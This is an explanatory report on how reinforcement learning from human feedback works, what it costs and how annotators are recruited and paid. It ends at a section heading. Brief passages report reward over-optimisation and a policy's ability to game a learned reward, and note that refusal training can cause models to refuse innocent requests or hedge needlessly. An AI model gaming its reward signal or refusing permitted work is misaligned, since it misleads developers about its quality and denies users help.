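# Reinforcement learning from human feedback for language models: the engineering it takes, what it costs and who can do it

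## What RLHF is and which engineering it requires

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI model on people's judgements of its output. In outline, people compare answers written by a language model, and a separate reward model learns to predict which answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, then makes the language model more likely to write answers that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI used RLHF to turn its text predictor GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

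### Why a base model does not follow instructions

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. This phase is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. Given some text, a base model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) calls such a model a "document generator", an apt name because the model continues a text the way texts of that kind usually continue. All later training is called post-training.

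A base model treats an instruction as text to continue. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives examples from GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments. It followed a question about the purpose of a list in a piece of code with four multiple-choice options, as an exam paper would.

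Both outputs are sensible continuations, because a page with one writing exercise often has several. The team picked these prompts to show the fault, and GPT-3 did answer the code question about half of the time. It therefore had the ability, but pretraining had not made the useful continuation the likely one.

### One prompt through the pipeline

The classic pipeline has four steps, illustrated here with a prompt to list five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. OpenAI's researchers wrote the prompt to resemble customers' requests, but the answers and scores below are invented.

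Supervised fine-tuning comes first. Annotators, who are people paid to write or judge answers, write good replies. The developers collect thousands of these and train the base model to predict them token by token. The training task is the same as in pretraining, with different text, but the model now usually answers when someone asks it something. However, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that this training does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice of synonym, and that it teaches the model to copy the poor examples along with the good ones.

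The next step is to collect preference comparisons. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to the career prompt. Answer A has five concrete ideas, and answer B has three followed by a paragraph of general encouragement. An annotator reads both and marks A as better. The annotator need not explain the choice or give a score.

The developers then build the reward model from a copy of the fine-tuned model. They replace the layer that outputs token probabilities with one that outputs a single number, and train the model on the comparisons until preferred answers tend to get the higher number. Only the difference between two scores has meaning. If A scores 1.3 and B scores 0.3, the difference of 1.0 means a predicted 73 per cent chance that an annotator would prefer A. The developers can now score answers that no annotator has read.

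The last step, reinforcement learning, uses the career prompt again. The language model, now called the policy, writes a new answer, or rollout, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) in the classic pipeline, then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. After many thousands of rollouts, the policy's answers to the career prompt are more like A. The team can then gather comparisons of the new policy's answers, retrain the reward model and repeat the reinforcement learning.

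Authors describe the same pipeline but count its steps differently. Ouyang and colleagues count three, because they treat the comparisons and the reward model as one step. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) counts two, reward modelling and policy optimisation, and treats supervised fine-tuning as preparation.

### The objective

The reinforcement learning step has a compact mathematical goal:

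$$\text{maximise}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the training set, $y$ is the answer that the policy $\pi$ generates, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for that answer. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and answers. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from that copy. It is the average, over the policy's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability. The developers choose the number $\beta$, which sets how strongly moving away is penalized. The amount subtracted from the reward, $\beta$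 times the KL divergence, is called the KL penalty.

Small differences in token probabilities compound over the length of an answer. Suppose answer A is 100 tokens long and the policy gives each token a probability 10 per cent higher than the reference model does. The ratios multiply, so the whole answer is nearly 14,000 times as probable under the policy, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 9.5. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the deduction is 0.95, which lowers A's score from 1.3 to 0.35. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the score would be 0.82. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts.

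Without the penalty, the policy drifts towards answers that the reward model can't score reliably, because the reward model was trained only on answers similar to the starting model's. When Ziegler and colleagues trained without the penalty in a test that rewarded cheerful text, the policy ended up writing fragments such as "easily easily easily!" Training past the point where a higher score still means a better answer is called over-optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues write that the penalty also discourages the policy from settling on a single way of answering.

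In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward is a fixed part of the environment, such as the points in a game, but in RLHF the developers have to create it. Nathan Lambert writes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this gives them more flexibility and control, but "at the cost of implementation complexity", because they have to train several models in sequence and then link them together while one is still being trained.

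### From simulated robots to InstructGPT

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to 2011, when two groups independently proposed learning a goal from comparisons instead of numerical rewards. The version used today goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), an OpenAI and DeepMind paper on Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors read a task description of one or two sentences, watched pairs of clips a second or two long and picked the better clip in each. About an hour of these comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which the researchers saw no clear way to write a reward by hand.

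Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a pretrained language model, a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. With 5,000 comparisons, they trained it to continue stories in a happier or more descriptive style, and annotators preferred its continuations to the original model's at least 86 per cent of the time. Training it to summarise took 60,000 comparisons, and the resulting model mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Annotators still preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96 per cent of the time. The researchers concluded that the annotators had been rewarding something other than what the researchers meant by quality.

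Stiennon and colleagues, also at OpenAI, kept the method but changed how they worked with annotators. They trained the annotators, answered their questions in a shared chat room and checked their work throughout the project. Annotators preferred the summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to those written by the Reddit posters 61 per cent of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only with supervised learning, they preferred the model's summaries to the posters' 43 per cent of the time.

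Ouyang and colleagues then extended RLHF from one task to the prompts OpenAI's customers submitted. RLHF's best-known result comes from their model, InstructGPT. Annotators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, annotators preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 per cent of the time.

Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of this result. The comparison is between a model that has been through the whole pipeline and a raw base model, and much of the gap closes before reinforcement learning. GPT-3 improved when the researchers put well-chosen examples into its prompt, again with supervised fine-tuning, and again with reinforcement learning. A separate group of annotators, who had supplied none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had. Both groups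 were judging answers to customers' requests, however. On several standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, RLHF lowered the scores, and the team recovered most of the loss by mixing pretraining text back into the training.

### The place of RLHF in 2026

In 2022, RLHF and the fine-tuning that prepared models for it made up nearly all of post-training. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk at Cornell University, Lambert (2026) now counts three families of methods: supervised fine-tuning, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program such as a test suite or an answer check computes the reward. He says developers added stages to the InstructGPT recipe in 2024. Large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning became central in 2025 with the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, and in 2026 several developers began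 to train many specialist models and merge them into one.

In *Rufus-Air*, a recipe published in September 2026, Chang, Cheng and colleagues at Amazon took an open base model of 106 billion parameters through a sequence of eight stages, including reasoning, coding, web search and other tool use, and put RLHF last. They wanted to expose the policy to the learned reward as briefly as possible, because a policy can game a learned reward more easily than a test suite.

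The RLHF stage improved answers to open-ended prompts, which the earlier stages could not do. On Arena-Hard v2, where another language model judges such answers, the win rate rose from 83 to 89 per cent on hard prompts and from 39 to 53 per cent on creative writing. Scores in mathematics and instruction following changed by at most 1.3 points. In this recipe, RLHF is a final stage for improving qualities that no program can check.

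It is harder to tell how large a part RLHF plays at the leading companies. Anthropic writes in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 that it engages crowd workers for "preference selection", among other work, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the post-training data. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, most providers depend heavily on RLHF and disclose little about how they do it.

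### Where the saved work went

Surveys of the field give much the same reason for using RLHF, which is that people can recognise good behaviour more easily than they can specify it. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, list among the method's advantages that nobody has to write a reward function by hand, and that judging an answer can be easier than demonstrating one. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the problem with hand-written rewards that developers hope to avoid. A reward for success alone often gives the system too little to learn from, so designers add rewards for intermediate signs of progress, and the system then learns to collect those without doing the task.

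Summarisation offers a fair test of learned rewards because a hand-written measure, ROUGE, already existed, and the learned reward was clearly better. ROUGE scores a summary by the words and phrases it shares with a reference summary. Stiennon and colleagues found that it agreed with annotators about 57 per cent of the time on summaries from supervised models, but only about 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from models after RLHF. Their learned reward models agreed with annotators 62 per cent of the time on the post-RLHF summaries. When they optimised summaries for each measure, quality peaked sooner and at a lower level with ROUGE than with the learned reward.

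Someone still has to define what counts as good output. Ziegler and colleagues told their annotators to penalise inaccurate summaries but did not tell them to penalise copying, and the resulting policy copied. Their instructions played the role that a reward function plays in ordinary reinforcement learning, so omitting a criterion from them had the same effect as omitting it from the function's code. The InstructGPT researchers also wrote the labelling instructions themselves and decided the borderline cases.

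Other engineering work is new. Ziegler and colleagues at first gathered comparisons and trained the reward model and the policy simultaneously in one distributed system, where a bug in any part would break the whole run. One such bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. The policy therefore kept writing fluent English while it was trained toward what annotators had rated lowest, which under the instructions was sexually explicit text. The researchers were asleep at the time and discovered the problem when the run had finished.

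Seven years later, Chang and colleagues could download a reward model and collect no new human judgements, but they still had to find prompts on which that model worked. With one varied public set, the reward model could not score the more complex instructions consistently, and the policy got worse at scientific reasoning. Another set made the policy worse at coding until they filtered the set from 112,052 examples down to 75,815.

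Writers on RLHF tend to claim that this work as a whole is costly, specific to each task and dependent on specialists. Each claim could be true without the others, and each needs different evidence.

Whether RLHF seems expensive depends on what it is compared with. Stiennon and colleagues list time and expense as a limitation of their method, while Ouyang and colleagues call the cost of InstructGPT modest compared with that of pretraining GPT-3. Figures for post-training as a whole also don't show what RLHF costs. Lambert warns that most groups are becoming unable to do complete post-training at the frontier, but he is referring to all kinds of reinforcement learning, not just RLHF.

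Here, engineering is task-specific if a team must redo design, data or tuning when the model, domain or desired behaviour changes. Evidence from the early papers is mixed. Ziegler and colleagues used one algorithm for all four of their tasks, but summarization took twelve times as many comparisons as the style tasks and used different settings. Stiennon and colleagues trained a model to summarize Reddit posts, and it also summarized news articles well without further training. Whether work carries over has to be assessed separately for each step.

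The claim about specialists mixes two kinds of expertise. Annotators need to tell a good answer from a bad one, which may take no training, as with the backflip, or professional training, as with a medical question. Engineers need to know how to build the reward model, choose the settings, keep the system running and notice when a rising score no longer means better output. Stiennon and colleagues needed both kinds. They used thousands of hours of annotators' time, and researchers spent a large amount of time keeping the judgements reliable. A project can also need one kind without the other. Chang and colleagues hired no annotators, but their report, which covers all eight stages, has 22 authors.

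## Collecting human judgements

A team that cannot download a suitable reward model has to collect human judgements before it can train one. Four projects published enough detail to follow this process from first prompt to finished dataset: OpenAI's summarisation models and InstructGPT, Anthropic's 2022 chat assistant, and Llama 2, an open model that Meta released in 2023.

### Choosing the prompts

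A reward model learns about the kinds of request annotators see. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts from requests customers had typed into a test page on OpenAI's website. They removed near-duplicates, took no more than 200 prompts from any one customer and filtered personal information out of the training set. They also split the training and test data by customer, so that the test measured how the model did with customers whose prompts were not in the training data.

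Annotators wrote the first prompts because customers seldom sent plain instructions to GPT-3. In the final training data, annotators wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, while customers wrote 26,584 of the 33,207 prompts for the reward model and all 31,144 for reinforcement learning.

Anthropic had its annotators write all the prompts for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022). Crowdworkers chatted with a model about any task they liked. At each turn the model produced two replies, the worker picked the better one, and the conversation continued, which gave about four comparisons per conversation. For a separate harmlessness dataset, workers tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful of the two. Those conversations drifted towards harm, and the researchers believe this made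 it difficult to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. They advise other teams to have annotators mostly pick the better reply in both kinds of conversation.

### Writing the guidelines

Guidelines define "better" for annotators. Before writing theirs, Stiennon and colleagues judged many pairs of summaries themselves, hired a few annotators to do the same and discussed the disagreements. The resulting instructions list six qualities in rough order of importance, from capturing the essence of the Reddit post to matching its style. The team had to amend the instructions to collect judgements of news summaries as well. Annotators were to give less weight to matching the author's purpose and to flowing sentences, the latter because the reference summaries of the news articles had started out as bullet points.

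For InstructGPT, OpenAI told annotators to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The evaluation guidelines still let annotators prefer an answer that was slightly less truthful or harmless if it was much more helpful and did not concern a high-stakes matter such as medical or legal advice.

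Suppose someone asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets. A cautious answer warns that the two can interact and tells the person to ask a pharmacist first. A more complete answer explains which kinds of tablet interact with ibuprofen, gives a maximum dose and lists warning signs, but does not mention that kidney disease makes the combination more dangerous.

Under the training guidelines, the annotator ranks the complete answer first because it helps the user more. Under the evaluation guidelines, the annotator ranks the cautious answer first. Suppose the complete answer is much more helpful and only slightly less safe. The exception still doesn't apply, because the question asks for medical advice. If the question had been about watering houseplants and the complete answer had an equally slight flaw, the annotator would have ranked the complete answer first under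 both sets of guidelines.

When a team changes its priorities, the preferred answer in a pair can become the rejected one, and the reward model then learns the opposite preference from the same two answers. The team can keep its prompts and answers, but people have to judge the affected pairs again. These judgements are the most clearly task-specific part of the data work. Ouyang and colleagues expected the right balance between helpfulness and caution to differ between products because applications carry different levels of risk, and they worried that a model trained to refuse dangerous requests might also refuse innocent ones.

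Meta had annotators judge helpfulness and safety in separate sessions under separate guidelines because, as *Llama 2* (2023) explains, instructions for making a bomb can be helpful but unsafe. Meta also discarded every safety comparison in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one. A reward model built mainly for safety predicted 56 per cent of annotators' choices on helpfulness, compared with 63 per cent for the helpfulness model. The gap was smaller for choices on safety, where the helpfulness model predicted 63 per cent and the safety model 65 per cent.

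Even a minor instruction to annotators can affect how the finished model behaves. OpenAI told annotators to reward answers that express uncertainty. InstructGPT then hedged on simple questions, and when someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the instruction partly caused the hedging.

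Bai and colleagues, by contrast, gave crowdworkers very little written instruction. They told them that lying isn't helpful, but otherwise let them decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They bet that a large and varied set of intuitive judgements would be worth as much, for the money, as a smaller set that researchers had checked closely.

### Recruiting and training annotators

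OpenAI found about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Candidates flagged sensitive passages, ranked answers and wrote replies to sensitive prompts. The researchers looked for at least 75 per cent agreement with their own flags and rankings, and an average mark of 6 out of 7 for the replies, but did not apply these thresholds strictly. They also asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge, because they could not legally hire by demographic group. They kept the team small so that they could talk to every member.

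Stiennon and colleagues put more of the effort into training. They paid new annotators to work through a shared set of comparisons, and for some of these immediately told them which summary the researchers had chosen and why. They removed annotators who were too slow or disagreed too often. For each comparison, annotators wrote down what a summary seemed to mean before reading the original post, which exposed ambiguities they would have missed after reading it. The researchers also held office hours, arranged occasional video calls to discuss disagreements and built their own website to manage the work.

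Anthropic's procedure was much simpler. Bai and colleagues noticed that roughly 20 crowdworkers were producing about 80 per cent of the data, so they reviewed only those people. They read the workers' conversations and kept those who wrote with sophistication and variety, assuming that people who write well also judge well. They didn't test the workers' judgement.

Agreement tests like OpenAI's are more common. According to the survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), teams usually screen annotators by their agreement with each other and with experts. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) says that some teams select the best performers as "super raters".

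It is less clear how much the choice of individual annotators matters once the guidelines are fixed. Ouyang and colleagues split their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72 per cent of the choices made by the groups they were trained on and 70 per cent of those made by the group left out. However, all five groups had passed the same screening and worked for the same researchers. Meta bought written example answers from several suppliers and found that the choice of supplier could markedly affect the finished model, so a team that hires a supplier still needs to check the data. Meta's researchers also checked 180 examples by hand and found that the model's own answers were often as good as those written by people. They stopped collecting written examples at 27,540 and moved the effort to comparisons.

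### Choosing the form of judgement

A numerical rating carries more information than a choice among responses. Ziegler and colleagues tried ratings from 1 to 10 but dropped them because they found it hard to gauge how well an annotator was doing. Later teams mostly asked annotators to choose, and sometimes to say how strong their preference was.

| Project | What annotators marked | Data for the reward model |
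|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | The better of two summaries, on a nine-point scale of confidence | 64,832 comparisons |
| Ouyang and colleagues | A ranking of four to nine answers, with ties allowed | Rankings for 33,207 training prompts |
| Bai and colleagues | One of two replies in a live chat, with strength of preference | About 162,000 comparisons |
| *Llama 2* | One of two answers, with four levels of preference | 1,418,091 comparisons |

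Ranking is a quick way to collect comparisons. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so ranking four answers gives six comparisons and ranking nine gives 36. InstructGPT's 33,207 rankings, each of four to nine answers, therefore contain between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. These are less informative than the same number of separate comparisons, because all the pairs in one ranking concern the same prompt and reflect the same person's reading of it.

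Meta preferred single pairs because they let it cover more prompts for the same effort. Annotators wrote a prompt, and two versions of the model answered it with varying amounts of randomness, so that the answers would differ. The annotators then had to choose one answer and mark it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. Bai and colleagues also recorded the strength of each preference, but used it only to drop the weakest ones. Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence judgements improved the reward model less than confident ones, but that including them was still better than dropping them.

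### Measuring agreement and auditing the work

Most of these judgements have no answer key, so teams compare people's judgements with each other. When people choose between two answers, agreement is the share of comparisons on which two people choose the same one. Two people guessing at random would agree about half the time.

InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time. In the summarisation project the figure was 72 per cent, and the researchers agreed with each other on 73 per cent of a comparable set, so the annotators were about as consistent as the people who had written the guidelines. *TaP* (2025), a framework for generating preference data, reports nearly 80 per cent agreement between people on 300 pairs, with ties allowed. Anthropic's crowdworkers agreed with its researchers about 63 per cent of the time. Ziegler and colleagues reported 38 per cent agreement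 between themselves and their annotators on Reddit summaries, but the annotators chose among four options, where guessing gives 25 per cent.

A simple model helps in reading these numbers. Suppose that every pair has a right answer and that each person finds it with probability $p$, independently of everyone else. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{agreement} = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

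At 72 per cent agreement, the probability $p$ that a label is right is about 0.83, so roughly one label in six is wrong. The majority of three such annotators would be right 92 per cent of the time and would agree with a fourth on 78 per cent of pairs. Stiennon and colleagues tried this where they had enough labels, and the majority of three annotators agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for a single annotator. They still bought only one label for most comparisons, to get as many comparisons as possible. Ouyang and colleagues did the same to save money.

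The assumption that a right answer exists is less certain. When the summarisation researchers discussed comparisons with each other, their agreement rose to about 95 per cent, which suggests that more disagreements came from oversights or unclear criteria than from fixed differences of taste. A second group of InstructGPT annotators, whom OpenAI had not screened, agreed with each other 77 per cent of the time, more than the screened group did, so high agreement does not prove good screening.

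Low agreement between annotators did not ruin the results. Bai and colleagues called their 63 per cent agreement rate poor, yet crowdworkers preferred the finished assistant's replies to those of professional writers about 57 per cent of the time, though the researchers treat this result with caution. In the summarisation project, leaving out the annotators who agreed least with others did not improve the reward model. Random mistakes largely cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but mistakes that most annotators share do not, and agreement rates cannot reveal them because people who make the same mistake agree with each other.

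Audits are also useful during a project because annotators' standards can shift as they gain experience. To check for this, Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons between an early model's summaries and human-written ones in most batches. A change in the early model's win rate would have indicated a shift in standards, but the rate stayed roughly constant. They also drew 10 to 20 per cent of every annotator's questions from a shared pool, and showed annotators the cases on which they disagreed. Meta made such feedback routine for its next generation of models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes reviews of the collected data that led to revised prompts and specific advice to annotators.

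### Collecting again as the policy changes

A reward model scores unfamiliar answers unreliably, so Meta collected its comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 weekly batches. Annotators compared answers from the latest version of the model before each new round of tuning. Meta trained five successive RLHF versions this way. About once a week for five weeks, Anthropic updated the models its crowdworkers talked to, which added 22,000 comparisons to the 140,000 it already had. InstructGPT was closer to a single pass, with most of its comparisons coming from models after supervised fine-tuning and only some from models after reinforcement learning.

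Developers add new batches of comparisons to the old ones. The first reward model for summaries learned from 10,790 comparisons and the last from 64,832, including all of the earlier ones. Meta also added about 1.5 million comparisons from public datasets, most of which covered writing by other models or people, to its own and saw no harm. For Llama 3, it again trained the reward model on everything available, but used only the latest batches when it trained the policy directly on comparisons. Developers therefore need more labels when the policy changes, but changing the guidelines can make existing labels wrong.

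The later batches are also harder to judge. When the summarisation researchers compared an early model's summary with a human-written one, they agreed with each other about 80 per cent of the time. When both summaries came from the same policy after reinforcement learning, they agreed about 65 per cent of the time. As the model improves, obvious failures become rarer, and annotators have to judge smaller differences between two decent answers.

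### When annotators lack the expertise

Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred answers with web links that did not work. Bai and colleagues had not expected the workers to check facts much, but they note that a dead link is probably one of the easiest falsehoods to detect. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) tested the problem more systematically by generating answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity. Overall preference scores underrepresented factual errors and inconsistency. Annotators preferred assertive answers, and assertiveness also distorted their marking of errors. Collecting more labels will not remove such biases, because annotators share them. The study also found preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive.

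OpenAI generally told InstructGPT's annotators to skip questions for which they lacked the expertise. The alternative is to send each question to someone who knows the subject. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, studied what a team loses if it fails to do this. Standard RLHF treats all comparisons as if they came from one person. In their model, the chance that a person prefers the first of two options is

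$$P = \frac{e^{\beta r_1}}{e^{\beta r_1}+e^{\beta r_2}}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the true rewards of the options and $\beta$ is the person's reliability on that particular comparison. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the one that sets the KL penalty.) If the first option is better by 1 point, someone with a $\beta$ of 1 picks it 73 per cent of the time, and someone with a $\beta$ of 0.1 picks it 52 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. The expertise problem is to choose people and comparisons well when the algorithm cannot see anyone's $\beta$.

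The experiment used two simulated control tasks and four simulated teachers, each reliable in a different region. A walking figure earned an average reward of 259 when the algorithm picked a teacher at random for each comparison, and 890 when it always picked the most reliable one. On the other task, balancing a pole on a cart, the average reward rose from 396 to 756, but single runs varied so widely that five runs give only a rough estimate of the gain. No teacher was good at judging comparisons that spanned two regions.

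The improvement is a rough upper limit, since the researchers told the algorithm which teacher was most reliable. With real people, a team would have to estimate that, and early attempts by Daniels-Koch and Freedman suggested that this is difficult. They used no human annotators or language models, but the reasoning also applies to language models. If a question about drug interactions goes to a random annotator, the label will be close to random, even if the team employs a pharmacist.

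### Paying professionals

In 2025 and 2026, AI companies were recruiting people who could judge specialised answers. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes platforms such as Mercor that place doctors, lawyers and engineers with AI companies to teach and grade models. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work through it each week, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them", 2026). Many take the work out of need. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees among the workers.

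Advertised pay varies widely even within a profession. *The AI Training Rate Card*, which the job board AITraining.jobs compiles from public listings, compared roles in law, medicine and finance open to US residents on 4 December 2026. The median rate ranged from 24 dollars an hour on the lowest-paying platform to 300 on the highest. These advertised rates do not show how many hours of work anyone gets.

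Much of this work involves more than choosing between two answers. The Chinese feature follows a former journalist, under the name Katya, who joined several hundred people on a Mercor project. They wrote questions that a user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of criteria for a good answer. One task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result. These professionals write a separate standard for each question, whereas InstructGPT annotators applied a general one. The lists are therefore even more specific to a task than the guidelines of 2022, and a list for one legal question is of little use for the next. Katya never learned which company the work was for, and Mercor's client cancelled the project within days of her start.

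### Rating work in 2026

OpenAI also still employs people for general rating. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a report by the news site 404 Media based on leaked documents and a person who works with the prompts, describes hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques a set of answers. Stiennon's annotators similarly wrote down their reading of a text before judging it. Under the guidelines, answers should be accurate and "appropriately warm", and contractors also mark down flattery and answers in which ChatGPT presents itself as human.

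The fullest account of working conditions is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), by the Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America, and the advocacy group TechEquity. They surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. They found respondents through social media and workers' networks, so people with complaints may be over-represented. The respondents include content moderators and search raters as well as people who rate chatbots. Their median pay was 15 dollars an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or 22,620 dollars a year. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30 per cent received pay for that time.

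Of the survey's respondents, 69 per cent had to meet an estimated time per task, and more than half of those said that the time was often too short to do the task accurately. A former worker for the platform Outlier described having five minutes to read an essay, grade it and write feedback. Some workers said they received no pay for time over the estimate. These conditions give annotators a reason to skip fact-checking, which Anthropic's crowdworkers neglected even without a time limit. Hurried annotators are likely to rely on the same cues, such as a confident tone, and so to make similar errors that do not cancel out across annotators.

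Unclear standards can also make labels inconsistent. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, only 14 per cent of respondents said that the measures for staying in good standing were completely clear, and 46 per cent received tasks for which they lacked training several times a week or more. One fact-checker described instructions that were revised three or four times in quick succession and guessed that they caused three-quarters of all unusable work. If annotators work from different versions, they answer different questions, as in the ibuprofen example, and the reward model averages over their labels.

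Companies do not always use the expertise they hire, either. One worker with a doctorate in science reported doing the same tasks as people without one. A business specialist had answers marked down by a reviewer with no business background. According to the survey report, Google's raters could at first skip answers that required specialist knowledge, but in late 2024 Google began encouraging them to rate whatever parts they understood. That is close to the random assignment that did badly in Daniels-Koch and Freedman's simulation. The survey did not compare labels made under good and bad conditions, so any resulting loss of accuracy remains unmeasured.

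Some annotators hand the judging to a chatbot. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand people. Two of them said that contractors had lost their jobs for using AI, and one said it happened all the time. According to an internal document, AI-detection software is unreliable and reviewers must not use it. They must instead judge the overall pattern of someone's work, looking for warning signs such as repetitive wording and very fast completion. They must not tell a contractor what made them suspicious, because that would make the next case easier to hide. On one Google project, by contrast, a rater recalled managers telling staff to ask Google's own model, Gemini, when they didn't know something, and to move on within five minutes.

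Cox also quotes a contractor who had worked for various AI companies and admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. One such person does little harm in a large pool. If honest annotators prefer an answer 80 per cent of the time and one label in a hundred is reversed, the figure drops to 79.4 per cent. A large pool gives less protection against secret use of AI, because many annotators may consult the same few models and add those models' preferences to the data. In *TaP*'s test, language models agreed with each other more than 90 per cent of the time and people nearly 80 per cent, so a team that watched only its agreement figures could mistake annotators' growing use of chatbots for better work.

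## Training the reward model

Developers need to turn a record of which answers people chose in comparisons into a function that gives any answer a score. They usually do this with a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

### From choices to scores

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every item has a hidden strength $p$, and that A beats B with probability $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$. An item three times as strong as another wins three comparisons in four. Strengths must be positive, while a neural network can output any number, so Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, writes each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the score. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r(A)}$ gives

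$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}} = \text{sigmoid}\big(r(A)-r(B)\big)$$

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Career answers A and B scored 1.3 and 0.3, a difference of 1, which the function turns into 1/(1 + 0.37), or 73 per cent.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, it tries to reduce the loss

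$$-\log\,\text{sigmoid}\big(r(\text{chosen})-r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

If the annotator chose A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the annotator chose B, it is −log 0.27, or 1.31. Training adjusts the score difference in proportion to the probability that the model gave to the response the annotator rejected, so a vote for B narrows the difference 2.7 times as much as a vote for A widens it. If 73 of 100 annotators choose A and 27 choose B, these adjustments cancel out when the difference is about 1. If all 100 choose A, no votes narrow the difference, and the loss keeps falling as it grows.

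The loss takes one line of code. According to the RLHF Book, most of the difficulty is in loading the data correctly and distributing the training across machines.

### Why the scores need normalising

Adding 100 to both scores leaves their difference at 1, so the loss is the same for scores of 1.3 and 0.3 as for 101.3 and 100.3. Annotators compare only answers to the same prompt, so the added amount can even vary from prompt to prompt without changing the loss, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution*. So if an answer to the career prompt scores 1.3 and an answer to a tax question scores 0.9, the scores don't show that the career answer is better.

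In theory, this offset is harmless. The policy that best satisfies the RLHF objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

and a constant added to every score for a prompt cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one. In practice, an arbitrary offset can make reinforcement learning less stable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends subtracting the average score of the policy's answers. The open-source library TRL offers a setting that penalises a non-zero average while the reward model is still training.

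The scale of the scores matters even in theory. In the same formula, doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so two reward models can rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different policies. Many teams therefore also divide the scores by their standard deviation, a step called whitening. Meta did this for *Llama 2* to keep training stable and to balance the reward against the KL penalty. A team that switches to a new reward model without rescaling its scores may change the relative strength of the KL penalty even if $\beta$ stays the same.

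### Accuracy and its limit

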